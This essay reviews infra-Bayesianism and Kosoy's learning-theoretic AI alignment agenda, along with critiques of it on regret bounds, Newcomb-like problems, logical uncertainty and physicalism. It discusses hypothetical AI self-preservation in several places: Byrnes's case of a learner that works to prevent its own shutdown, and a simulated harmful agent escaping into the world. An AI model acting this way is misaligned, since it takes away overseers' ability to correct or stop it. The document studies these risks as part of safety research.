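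This doubt is about timing, so a long pause in AI development could remove it. A pause would not affect the Napoleon objection, which concerns how much the theory can reveal about opaque systems. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, writes that successful governance would only provide more time, and that people should use that time to pursue her agenda.

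*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes her plan for developing a practical system in stages. Researchers would start with a toy model that makes unrealistic assumptions and gradually relax them. At an intermediate stage, they would have a model that someone could conceivably implement if all other work on AI capabilities stopped for 100 years. The final system might be an algorithm with guarantees that engineers have formally verified in its code, or something only loosely based on the theory, with arguments for why the differences don't matter. It might or might not resemble deep learning.

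In 2023, Kosoy told Petillo that she expected it would be multiple decades before AI posed an existential risk. Progress since then has supported Matolcsi's side of this argument. By October 2026, the trained network GPT-6 Astra could improve Kosoy and Pathak's bandit algorithm, while the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built the same year, could handle only small problems.

The same progress might help the theory catch up. A reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* observed that many people want to automate AI alignment research but few have thought hard about what the automated researchers should do, and suggested that they solve Kosoy's problems. Trained networks could then help develop the theory even if it never described them.

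### What a regret bound would have to rule out

Byrnes's 2021 critique starts by distinguishing two ways of doing safety research. In algorithms-first research, people choose a type of algorithm that might lead to powerful AI and look for ways to make it safe. In desiderata-first research, which is Kosoy's approach, they define a property that would make an AI safe and then look for an algorithm that provably has it. Byrnes does not think the starting point matters much, because anyone who proves that an algorithm behaves well can call the proved property a desideratum, and people who start from desiderata usually have some algorithms in mind.

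He is bothered that proofs of regret bounds look like ordinary statistics and hardly mention the failures that worry safety researchers. These failures include an AI tampering with its own reward signal and an AI resisting people's attempts to correct it or switch it off (a lack of corrigibility). A regret bound rules out such failures only indirectly, because they would lead to a bad score on a well-chosen objective.

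This is the earlier inequality, with ε given by the regret bound. Byrnes can't point to a flaw in the argument, but it seems too easy to him, because provable corrigibility looks very hard for every algorithm he has considered that could plausibly reach human-level intelligence. He suspects that the hard part is now proving the bound.

He tests this suspicion on one of Kosoy's protocols. It follows what she calls the Hippocratic principle, that an AI shouldn't make things worse, by the user's expectations, than if the user had carried on alone. The AI and the user share a keyboard, and the user regularly reports how likely success and failure are over the next hour, day or month. The AI learns to predict what the user would do next and how the user would later judge the results. It could then sample five courses of action the user might take over the next hour and carry out the one it expects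 to leave the user most optimistic.

Choosing from a small sample limits the danger. If the user has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour, the chance that at least one of five independent samples would cause one is at most

1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%

Even if the AI always mistakes a disastrous option for the best one, the risk stays below 5%. The rest of the time, it probably does better than the user would have. The AI takes over only when it calculates that the benefit outweighs the added risk, and it can repeat the process after an hour.

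Byrnes accepts that this system would be safe if its predictions were accurate and it could affect the world only through the keyboard, but he questions how it would learn to predict accurately. If the user is writing a post about AI safety and is about to have a new idea, the AI has to think of the idea independently and work out its consequences to predict what will come of it. Byrnes doesn't believe that an algorithm can do this just by adjusting the probabilities on a fixed list of hypotheses. He expects it to need trial and error over its own thoughts, as when a person lying still in bed follows a promising line of thought and drops an unpromising one.

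An AI that learns like this is already pursuing a goal, such as understanding the subject better. It might work out that it will understand more if nobody can switch it off, and then look for a way to prevent a shutdown. This could happen while it is still learning, before it predicts anything well. The regret bound would then be false, so proving it would require first showing that the AI doesn't behave this way.

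Byrnes makes the same argument about ontological crises, which happen when an agent's improved model of the world no longer contains the things its goals refer to. Suppose a certain type of AI performs badly after such a crisis unless it has a special component to deal with it. A regret bound can then hold only for AIs of that type that have the component, so its proof has to cover the component and therefore the crisis.

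### Kosoy's answers to Byrnes

Kosoy replied with a comparison to cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard, without listing every way an attacker might try to break it. The theorem covers all attacks that the model allows. She thinks this took a lot of hard work, and expects safe protocols for AI to do so too. She also uses the failures on Byrnes's list to check whether her models have left something out or assumed the problem away.

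The comparison is convincing for an algorithm that researchers have designed and can analyse in full, but less so for a network whose learned procedure nobody understands. Applying it to such a network requires assuming that training produces a good predictor with no harmful aims of its own, and Byrnes argues that this assumption may be false.

Kosoy treats a regret bound as a standard for algorithms, not a description of them. In later comments, she went further, saying that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. In her view, deep reinforcement learning satisfies such bounds, but researchers don't yet know how to describe the prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

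If she is right, trained networks already have a guarantee of the kind she wants. But people could not use it to show that a network is safe, because they would not know which worlds it covers or how large ε is after a given amount of training. The guarantee is also Bayesian, so showing that the networks have low regret under infra-Bayesian laws would take further work.

Byrnes also thought that simple Bayesian updating gave an AI no way to develop aims of its own. Kosoy disagreed, because a hypothesis in the prior can describe a harmful agent, and a learner that comes to trust the hypothesis may act as that agent wants. She accepted his point about trial and error over thoughts, and said she was already trying to formalise it. Her model, which she now calls a metacognitive agent, can run programs internally and learn from their outputs, and can also act on the outside world.

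*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that a metacognitive agent that is certain running a program never has side effects might simulate a harmful agent, which then escapes into the outside world. Kosoy suggests assuming, as an approximation, that most programs do no irreversible harm when the agent runs them. She adds that some programs probably would, and that randomising the code slightly might help. So the theory does need to address explicitly at least one of the failures Byrnes had in mind, as he predicted. But so far it does this with a general assumption about programs, which may not require the long discussion of individual failures that he expected.

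### Language models and imitation

Deep learning theory might eventually supply the missing prior. Kosoy has said that researchers will more likely than not have a pretty good theory within a decade. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that three-layer networks can learn anything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth components can express. Their result covers learning from fixed data, but does not cover agents whose actions change what they see. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that transformers, the networks behind current language models, may already learn efficiently under the rich and tractable prior Kosoy seeks. Kosoy speculated to Petillo that such a prior would exploit how the world breaks down into parts, and into processes at different scales of space and time.

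She says she doesn't prioritize deep learning theory because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough could make AI more powerful as well as easier to understand. She also wants a theory that covers people, so that it can explain how an AI might learn human values. Another of her reasons is that future AI may not use today's algorithms.

Kosoy's own account of language models makes capability weaker evidence of infra-Bayesian learning. In a note from the time of GPT-3, Kosoy considered a learner that does well only in realizable settings. If the learner had enough computing power, a human mind could become realizable for it, though the whole world would not. The learner could then imitate human reasoning to deal with a world it could not model directly. A very capable language model might therefore cope with an unpredictable world by imitating people rather than through infra-Bayesian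 learning of its own.

Kosoy thought progress might then level off near human ability until researchers discovered what was missing. A commenter replied that imitators could write out their reasoning step by step, and that developers could use this as better training data for the next generation. Kosoy doubted that this would lead to superintelligence, because a model that copies a stream of thought cannot tell the important parts from incidental wording. She agreed that the plateau might be short. She also suggested that imitating longer stretches of coherent thought might take much more data, in which case imitators could automate many jobs before they could do AI research.

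This scenario has not had a clean test, because developers now also train language models with rewards for solving problems. Those rewards provide some of the information about which thoughts matter that pure imitation lacks. In her 2023 interview with Petillo, Kosoy worried that an AI able to protect people from dangerous AI would need plans and models of the world far beyond those in its training data. She thought it extremely unclear whether existing algorithms could generalise that far and remain aligned. Her concern is a reason to want guarantees that hold outside the training data, but it does not show that infra-Bayesian guarantees are the right ones.

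### Evidence from real networks

No one appears to have derived and tested a distinctively infra-Bayesian prediction about a trained neural network. Aryal and colleagues programmed the maximin rule into their working agent, so it does not test such a prediction.

Kosoy told Petillo that her work had much less contact with experiments than singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's errors affects what it learns. She hoped to set up an experimental group eventually. She said a useful theory might imply that most learning systems generalise wrongly in some particular way, and experimenters might then find real systems doing so. The example projects that Kosoy offered new researchers in 2025 were all theoretical. They included selection theorems and the learnability of decision rules for credal sets, both of which could help explain when training would produce an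 infra-Bayesian agent.

Researchers have measured the regret of language models in repeated decisions and games, and designed a training method that reduces it where the models did badly. They also proved that this kind of training can make a very simple attention-based network implement a known no-regret algorithm. Regret in trained networks can therefore be studied with both experiments and proofs. But these results use the measure of regret from ordinary online learning, and low regret by that measure does not show that a network has learned a law or chooses actions according to the worst case that law allows.

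The classical Bayesian ideal also has some loose empirical support. Peter Bloem found that training a network on the outputs of random computations, a task inspired by Solomonoff induction, improves its later performance on text. This fits the idea that networks benefit from a general preference for simple patterns, a preference that Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents could share.

A more direct test would look for behaviour that no single prior can explain. Suppose a network can bet for or against some event, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. If p is the probability of the event, the two bets have expected values of

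1.10p − (1 − p) and 1.10(1 − p) − p

The expected values of the two bets always add up to 10 cents, so at least one bet is favourable for any p. A Bayesian that maximises expected money will therefore always accept at least one. An infra-Bayesian agent whose credal set allows any p from 0.4 to 0.6 values each bet by its worst case, 1.10 × 0.4 − 0.6, which is a loss of 16 cents, so it declines both. Experimenters could check whether networks decline both bets more often when the event is hard to predict, and whether they do so only after training with adversaries.

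Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because a risk-averse network might also decline both bets. Results from language models would be especially hard to interpret, because people often refuse such bets too and a model might just have learned this from human writing.

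## Does it solve the problems of embedded agency?

Infra-Bayesianism could answer the theoretical questions that prompted it even if it doesn't describe any trained network. Many of these questions come from the study of embedded agency. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses AIXI to illustrate what existing theories lack. AIXI is uncomputable but the environments it reasons about are computable, so the agent is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its world. The paper calls such agents dualistic because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through actions and observations. A real agent is part of its world, which can damage it and may contain other agents just as complex.

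In his longer critique, Matolcsi assessed the theory on each of these problems. He had expected the imposing formalism to solve most of them, and was surprised by how few results there were. In February 2023, he could rarely name a useful property that someone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. In retrospect, he found this understandable, since the problems are hard and basically two people had worked on the theory for a few years. He added that Kosoy had never claimed that one theory could solve them all.

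### Traps, nonrealizable worlds and other agents

Matolcsi considers traps the most serious shortcoming of AIXI as a model of a real agent. Suppose a familiar action earns a reward of 0.5 per round, while an untried one either earns 1 per round or kills the agent. If the agent has a long life ahead and thinks the chance of death is above one half, it never tries the new action, so it never finds out whether it was wrong. If it thinks the chance is lower, it tries the action and may die.

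Infra-Bayesianism was not designed to solve the problem of traps, and it can make the agent more timid. Under a law that leaves open whether an untried action is deadly, the agent plans for the worst case and avoids the action, even if it is safe. Matolcsi wrote that traps would need a completely separate theory, and that Kosoy had only unexplored ideas for one. Kosoy and her colleagues have since proved regret bounds, but these avoid the problem because they concern bandits or episodes that start afresh.

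Infra-Bayesianism was designed to handle nonrealizability. Matolcsi saw an improvement over classical learning theory on this problem but could not tell how large it was. The later theorems give definite learning rates, and Gelb's method derives true laws from complicated models. Both make the improvement easier to measure, but an agent can still meet its guarantee while behaving foolishly, as in the hot stove example.

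Kosoy has also described a problem for Bayesian agents that can be copied, which arises even when the physical world is realizable. Suppose each robot in a group flips a fair coin and becomes two robots if it lands heads. Two thirds of the resulting robots will remember heads, even though the coin is fair. A learner could allow for this simple bias, but in general no single Bayesian hypothesis gives the right distribution of memories for the average robot at every moment.

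Games between similar agents are a special case of nonrealizability. Matolcsi found only "the most preliminary results" on such games. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy had told Filan that she did not yet have a good solution.

The regret bounds of 2024 to 2026 do not show that infra-Bayesian agents would learn to cooperate, because they concern a single learner facing Murphy. In the repeated game described earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. Against an opponent who might do anything, a player can guarantee only 1, by defecting. Two infra-Bayesian agents that defect forever each get this guaranteed 1, though they could have had 3. They might do better if each considered a law under which the other rewards cooperation, but someone would have to prove that two agents learning at the same time would both come to rely on such laws.

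### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

Matolcsi judges infra-Bayesianism most favourably on Newcomb-like problems, which he thinks it is well equipped to handle, although he is not convinced that they matter much. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor Omega expects the agent to take only the opaque box. Omega is never wrong, so the agent gets more money by taking only the opaque box.

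The usual mathematics of learning agents can't represent Omega, because Omega responds to an agent's policy and the mathematics only describes environments that respond to its actions. Appel and Kosoy's first solution was the Nirvana trick. They replaced the problem with a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction Omega might have made, and gave the agent Knightian uncertainty about which one it is in. If the agent acts against the prediction, it goes to "Nirvana", where it gets infinite reward.

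| Policy | Reward if Omega predicted one box | Reward if Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box, no Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take both, no Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one box, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both, with Nirvana | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without the trick, Murphy can give a one-boxing agent an empty box, so the agent takes both boxes. With the trick, Murphy avoids every case in which the prediction fails, so the agent takes one box.

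A commenter on Matolcsi's critique thought that adding infinite rewards contributed nothing to the solution of Newcomb's problem. Someone adds the rewards by hand to the cases they want to exclude, and the maximin rule then ignores those cases. The commenter asked why not simply cross the cases out, and wrote that "we just got out what we put in". Kosoy has confirmed that an agent that assumes the best case would make the same choice if failed predictions brought an infinite penalty. This supports part of the criticism, because it means that the pessimism that distinguishes infra-Bayesianism is not what solves Newcomb's problem.

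Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an explanation of the theory that Matolcsi recommends, drew a similar objection. A reader suggested that the trick merely disguises an agent that follows evidential decision theory, meaning that it treats its own action as evidence about the world, and gives no credence to worlds where Omega is wrong. The reply was that this is correct for Newcomb's problem but not for counterfactual mugging. In that problem, Omega flips a fair coin. If it falls heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it falls tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth

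0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars

on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An evidential agent that has already seen heads compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its update rule preserves the choice that looked best before the flip.

### Kosoy's reply and Gelb's formalization

One of Kosoy's two answers to the commenter was that the theory no longer needs the trick. It can use distributions whose probabilities add up to less than one, and let the probability of a branch fall to zero when the agent contradicts the prediction. Appel has likewise written that the trick went from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly from the most elegant version of the mathematics.

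Gelb worked this out in December 2025 in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. The hidden state of the world, which Murphy chooses, includes the policy that Omega predicted. If the agent's action differs from that policy, the branch ends in a logical contradiction and has no probability. Gelb measures results as losses between 0 and 1, so a branch with no probability adds nothing to the expected loss. A contradiction is therefore still the best possible outcome for the agent, though no longer an infinitely good one, and Murphy has no reason to choose it. One general rule thus achieves something close to the crossing out that the commenter asked for.

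Gelb also applies the method to XOR blackmail. An agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the agent will pay. The blackmailer writes a letter demanding $1,000 and stating that either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay, and sends it only if this is true. An agent that always pays gets the letter 99% of the time and loses an average of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that refuses loses an average of $10,000. The evidential agent pays, because paying would be good evidence that it has no termites. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, so it gives the right answer here but the wrong one in Newcomb's problem.

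| Problem | Best policy | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Takes both | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Functional decision theory also recommends the best policy in all three. Gelb regards infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that a learning agent could run the approximation as code.

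Kosoy also gave a related answer, which she considered more important. She thinks causal and evidential decision theory are too simple to be useful comparisons, because they assume the agent already knows how its world works. She would instead ask what happens when a learning agent plays a Newcomb-like game many times. Classical reinforcement learners fail in some of these games, but according to Kosoy, an infra-Bayesian learner provably converges to the best reward under a condition called pseudocausality. She added that this is a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm itself. Blindly trying out policies with Exp3 would meet the standard, but without using any regularities in the world. Problems like counterfactual mugging also need laws with hidden states, and when she wrote, nobody had an algorithm with a good regret bound for those.

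The commenter's criticism is fair for a single game, where the modeller specifies how the predictor behaves and the agent only has to calculate. The 2026 experiment with Newcomb's problem had the same limitation. The criticism is weaker for a learning agent. If Gelb's model of the game is one of many hypotheses that the agent considers, the agent has to discover that the model holds, and it must then move towards the best policy to keep its regret low.

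### Transparent boxes and pseudocausality

Infra-Bayesianism gives the wrong answer in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take just that box. An agent that would do this gets $1 million. But Murphy can choose the case where Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both. The second box is then empty, so the agent never gets the chance to contradict the prediction. The most it can guarantee is $1,000, by taking both boxes when the second is empty. This guarantee is the same whatever the agent would do on seeing a full box, so it is indifferent about that choice and expects the box to be empty.

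A small amount of noise fixes the problem if the game repeats. Suppose that even when Omega predicts that the agent would take both, it fills the box with a probability ε. A false prediction is then likely to come to light eventually, because the agent sees a full box and takes only that one. On a scale where $1,001,000 is a loss of 0 and leaving with nothing is a loss of 1, Murphy's best result against such an agent over n games is

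worst average loss = max over k of (1 − ε)^k × [0.999k + 0.001(n − k)] / n

where k is the number of games with a false prediction. This is the result for ε = 1%:

| Number of games | Agent that always takes both boxes | Agent that takes only a full second box, but both if it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.989 | 0.004 |

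The last column approaches 0.001, the loss from winning $1 million every time. Matolcsi considers the failure relatively minor because a little randomness removes it.

The version without noise violates pseudocausality. A problem violates this condition if some inferior policy differs from the best one only in situations that never occur under the inferior policy. Here, always taking both boxes is inferior, but it differs from a winning policy only when the second box is full, and an agent that always takes both boxes never sees a full box. Gelb's theorem on repeated games requires pseudocausality.

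Critics can object that this condition excludes the cases the theory gets wrong. The commenter saw the transparent version as proof that the Nirvana trick returns whatever assumptions people put into it. Another reader thought the failure showed that the theory focuses on which actions look good across a distribution, when a decision theory should identify what logically causes a program to succeed. Kosoy saw some truth in this, but replied that beliefs have to take a form an agent can learn, and cannot just be "a god-given system of logical relationships".

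Kosoy leans towards thinking that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in these cases. The best policy might require an agent to act on a hypothesis after seeing something that the hypothesis rules out completely, but a learner that sees this has to drop the hypothesis and rely on the others. She also pointed out that every decision theory needs some test of which problems are fair. As Eliezer Yudkowsky has observed, a problem could reward agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but this would not make it irrational to choose in other ways. The commenter still expected learning agents to learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that this could be proved impossible, but she did not have a proof.

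Her argument is a good reason to include pseudocausality in a theory of learning. It is less convincing as a claim about rationality in general, since agents that would take only the full box leave with $1 million. The dispute matters less in practice if every real predictor sometimes makes the right kind of error. But the agent must play many more than 1/ε games, so with an error rate of one in a million it would need many millions.

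### Can it deal with logical uncertainty?

An embedded agent is also uncertain about facts that it could in principle work out, such as what a long program will output. Abram Demski, who prefers to build a decision theory on logical induction, objected in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that infra-Bayesianism doesn't "respect logic", meaning that it doesn't require an agent to be certain of what it has proved.

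In the problem he had in mind, Troll Bridge, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a flaw in its logic, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10. It would then cross only if its logic were flawed, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing is bad, then crossing is bad. The agent can prove this conditional statement, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, then lets it prove that crossing is bad. It therefore refuses to cross, whatever it believed at the start, though it could have crossed safely.

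Kosoy asked for a specific scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it did not respect logic. Demski did not have one and did not claim that one existed. He found it quite plausible that such an agent would handle Troll Bridge, because it would eventually discard any hypothesis that performed badly there. He objected that this would not explain how an agent that reasons logically should think about the bridge. This objection is about understanding and doesn't count against the theory's guarantees. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what would come of it.

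Kosoy's approach to logical uncertainty is the metacognitive agent, which she called Turing reinforcement learning at the time. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the world and about the outputs of the programs it can run, and its beliefs connect the two. Demski agreed that this might well deal with logical uncertainty, but he wanted a more general account of how beliefs can change through thought alone. For example, a person may sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer view, without being able to name any new evidence. Kosoy answered that one can treat such a change as an update on hidden evidence, which in her agent comes from the programs. Demski preferred a theory that does not have to describe the hidden evidence.

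He also pointed out that a logical inductor learns every pattern that one of its traders can exploit, while in an infra-Bayesian learner only the most useful law comes to dominate. For example, if one law describes every second bit of a sequence and another describes every third bit, a logical inductor learns both patterns. An infra-Bayesian learner may settle on whichever law is more useful, unless its prior also includes a law that combines them.

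The two also disagreed about what agents can value. Suppose an agent's only goal is for someone to press a button eventually. The agent can always put this off until tomorrow, and no finite wait proves that it has failed. Demski argued that logical induction can represent such a goal and that people's values might be similar, because they are the endpoint of a long process of reflection. Kosoy was sceptical of goals that involve unlimited time, and thought that human values might be more or less fixed. She said she would be convinced by a theory that kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more kinds of goals, but logical induction did not seem to be one. Demski agreed, though he suspected that a broader theory could contain both.

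Demski also asked Kosoy about approximate search. He regards search as a basic form of logical uncertainty, because an agent that is still searching does not know what its own criteria would select. The efficient algorithms Kosoy hopes for would make a separate theory of search less necessary. Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 bandit learner is a small step in this direction, because it keeps its regret bound even though it finds the best arm only approximately.

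### What infra-Bayesian physicalism adds

Matolcsi found the questions behind infra-Bayesian physicalism more interesting than the others, and more likely to matter for alignment. One of them is how to apply Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. AIXI applies it to programs that produce its own observations. The laws of physics may be short, but a program that predicts what a particular camera will record must also specify where in the universe the camera is and how to translate particles into pixels. This extra part, called a bridge rule, can be far longer than the laws.

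AIXI therefore treats some absurd hypotheses as plausible. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI might hypothesize that a constant of nature changes whenever this happens. Physicists would dismiss this immediately, because describing one camera and one towel in terms of fundamental physics is very complicated. But for an agent that describes the world through its own pixels, the hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics.

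*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, uses hypotheses that jointly describe the physical universe and the outputs of computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe runs. Kosoy explained the idea to Filan with the example of an agent that wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers two cases. In one, its own program would output "lift the left hand" if given a red room as input, and in the other it would output "lift the right hand". If the physical universe looks different in the two cases, the universe is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the red room. If the universe looks the same, nothing in it depends on the program's output. The agent can therefore find itself in a description of the world without using a bridge rule.

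Matolcsi called this a promising attempt, but noted that the true hypothesis still isn't short, because it has to include beliefs about the outputs of computations and how they relate to physics. Kosoy answers that any agent needs such beliefs. Matolcsi was still confused about parts of the argument and thought it might contain an unnoticed mistake, since there were no real proofs yet.

The approach also deals with a problem Paul Christiano raised about AIXI. Since AIXI favours short descriptions of its own observations, it may come to believe that it is in a simulation run from an easily described place in some universe. A physicalist agent has no preference for such places, so this argument does not persuade it that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi counted this in the theory's favour, but warned that few people had looked for other arguments that might persuade it. He was also unsure whether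 an AI should ignore simulations, because an AI without human values might spare humanity if it suspected that whoever runs the simulation cares about people.

Physicalism offers an answer to ontological crises too. An AI might learn to value people and then read in a chemistry textbook that there are only atoms. A physicalist agent values computations, such as those that make up a person's thoughts, and these do not disappear when it adopts a better theory of matter. Matolcsi took it as a good sign that a theory built for one problem had solved another. But he was uncomfortable with physicalism's assumption that value depends only on which computations run. This assumption implies that one could simulate the moments of a person's life a thousand years apart and out of order without losing anything of value.

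Marcus Ogren makes a stronger version of the argument in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025). He lists several more problems that physicalism addresses, including how to define when two agents have the same goals, and takes this as evidence of a "deeper truth". The breadth is impressive, but several of these solutions assume that only computations matter. Someone who rejects that assumption has to give up all of those solutions, so they are not independent evidence.

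### Ice cream and torture

Matolcsi nevertheless concluded that physicalism was basically "a failed framework" because of the monotonicity principle. In the original version, an agent can want a program to run or be indifferent to it, but it cannot want the program not to run.

Kosoy traced this to the bridge transform in her interview with Filan. The transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because any description of the universe might leave out finer details, and something smaller than quantum fields might be running the program. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about this and assumes the worst case. For a bad program, that means it is already running somewhere, so the agent can do nothing to prevent it.

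Suppose the agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years, and a child will get an ice cream in return. Say that the ice cream is worth 1 and the torture −1,000,000, and that it makes no difference how many times the universe runs the same computation. The worst case is that the torture is already happening somewhere and the ice cream isn't. The values are then

accept: −1,000,000 + 1 = −999,999

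refuse: −1,000,000 + 0 = −1,000,000

so the agent accepts. Without the hidden torture, refusing would be worth 0 and accepting −999,999.

Kosoy agreed that this is a serious problem. The best reply Matolcsi had heard from her was that the universe available to the agent is probably finite, so any region it fills with suffering can't be filled with happiness, which it would usually prefer. This helps when happiness and suffering compete for the same space, but Matolcsi found cases where suffering is useful to the agent. The agent would not object to putting everyone on Earth in labour camps if this let it colonise space slightly sooner. Once it had created most ordinary pleasures, it might also torture someone to create the new experience of rescuing them. Matolcsi wrote that he would prefer an AI that kills everyone to one that cannot conceive of anything worse than non-existence.

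In a follow-up, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, Matolcsi argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism has the same problem under one further assumption. The assumption is that the badness of torturing N perfect copies of a person grows more slowly than N. This seems reasonable to him because a computer that performs every step twice to catch errors is arguably running two copies, and few people would think that this makes a simulated torture twice as bad. Suppose the badness is 1,000,000 × √N. The extra badness of one more copy is then about

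500,000 / √N

The agent knows nothing about the inside of quarks, so it assumes the worst, which is that they are full of copies of the same torture. With 10^20 hidden copies, one more adds only 0.00005, which is much less than the value of the ice cream.

Kosoy answered that this follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. Physicalism assumed this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a finer description of the world. She conjectured that this would be important for learning, but did not know whether it was necessary. The value formula for a prior over laws supports her answer. Give a weight of 1% to a law on which there are no hidden copies, and 99% to one that leaves the matter open. Compared with refusing, accepting the deal is worth about

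0.01 × (1 − 1,000,000) + 0.99 × 1 ≈ −9,999

so the agent refuses. Matolcsi's argument therefore applies to an infra-Bayesian agent only if its prior gives almost no weight to such laws. But no observation could show that quarks contain no suffering, so the agent's decision would always depend on the prior that its designers chose.

Dearnaley, who objected earlier that some states are worse than disorder, proposed a different remedy. In his "Meso-Bayesianism", Murphy pushes the world towards its most disordered state instead of its worst one, so he would not fill quarks with torture. But the agent's calculated value would then no longer be a lower limit on its expected reward, and getting that limit was the reason for assuming the worst.

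### Physicalism without monotonicity

Ogren's paper removes the principle from physicalism itself. It credits all of the mathematics to Kosoy, the theory's originator. The original bridge transform includes every possibility consistent with a hypothesis, including the possibility that the universe runs every program. The new one, which Ogren calls conservative, starts from the possibilities in which the physical universe determines as few facts about computations as possible. A hypothesis can then imply that a program isn't running, and the agent can want to keep it from running. In the ice-cream example, an agent with such a hypothesis can refuse.

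This meets the objection that led Matolcsi to call the framework a failure, but the new transform has its own drawback. Learning more about the world should rule possibilities out and never add any. Ogren gives a small example where this fails, with one physical state and one computation that has two possible results. A completely ignorant agent concludes that physics has no connection to the computation, so the universe isn't running it. If the agent then narrows its beliefs to a single result, it concludes that the universe is running the computation after all. Under the old transform, ignorance gave an agent reason to fear that a program was running, while in this example the new transform leads an ignorant agent to conclude that the program isn't running, and neither response seems quite right.

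Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has defined regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible, let alone proved a bound on it. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that one obstacle is memory, because an agent that might be a simulation with false memories can't be sure of anything it remembers. In her solution, the agent takes responsibility only for what it does after a continuous series of real experiences, and treats any other copy of itself as part of the outside world.

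This solution affects how physicalist agents handle Newcomb-like problems. Kosoy says they would take one box in the repeated transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where ordinary infra-Bayesian agents have trouble. But in another variant, the agent first presses button A or button B, and Omega then fills a box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An agent that presses A may regard the version of itself that pressed B as someone else, whose choice it cannot predict, and so take both boxes.

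## Why is it so hard to read, and is the heavy mathematics necessary?

Physicalism is hard to judge partly because calculating anything with it is hard. In his longer critique, Matolcsi wrote that working out even the simplest toy example was "a huge struggle". One of physicalism's standard building blocks is a probability distribution over convex sets of distributions over sets of sets of computations. Three computations that each output yes or no have 2^3 = 8 possible combinations of results, and there are 2^8 = 256 sets of these combinations. A single distribution over those sets takes 255 numbers to write down. A convex set of such distributions is a region in a 255-dimensional space, and the building block spreads probability over many such regions. With five computations, a single distribution takes more than four billion numbers.

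### Readers who gave up

Ordinary infra-Bayesianism uses simpler objects, but Matolcsi spent three months on it and did not come close to understanding it in detail. He also reported Kosoy saying that only three people fully understood the original posts.

Adam Shimi, who wrote one of the first guides to the theory in January 2021, found the posts "really dense" and too much like a textbook. He blamed the complexity of the theory and its unexplained links to earlier research, though he thought Kosoy and Appel were very good at giving the intuition behind each idea. He admitted that he was not sure he understood every result.

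In March 2022, Abram Demski's *Job Offering* advertised for someone to explain the theory better. Demski thought the theory very promising because its guarantees cover an agent's decisions as well as its predictions. One person who replied had "read" four of the posts on the theory before "bouncing off" them, and after another try still could not say in words what an inframeasure was. Only after looking for recorded lectures and finding none did this reader realise that the posts were original research, not an account of an established subject.

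One reviewer of Appel and Kosoy's introduction called the series their favourite work on agent foundations from 2020, "without actually understanding it". Praise like this shows that the theory's aim is attractive, but it is little evidence that the mathematics achieves it.

On the forum LessWrong, the index *Infra-Bayesianism* lists 62 comments on the introduction, 20 on the first technical post, 7 on the second and 1 on the third. This drop fits the complaints that the work is hard to read, though technical posts usually get fewer comments.

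### Where the difficulty comes from

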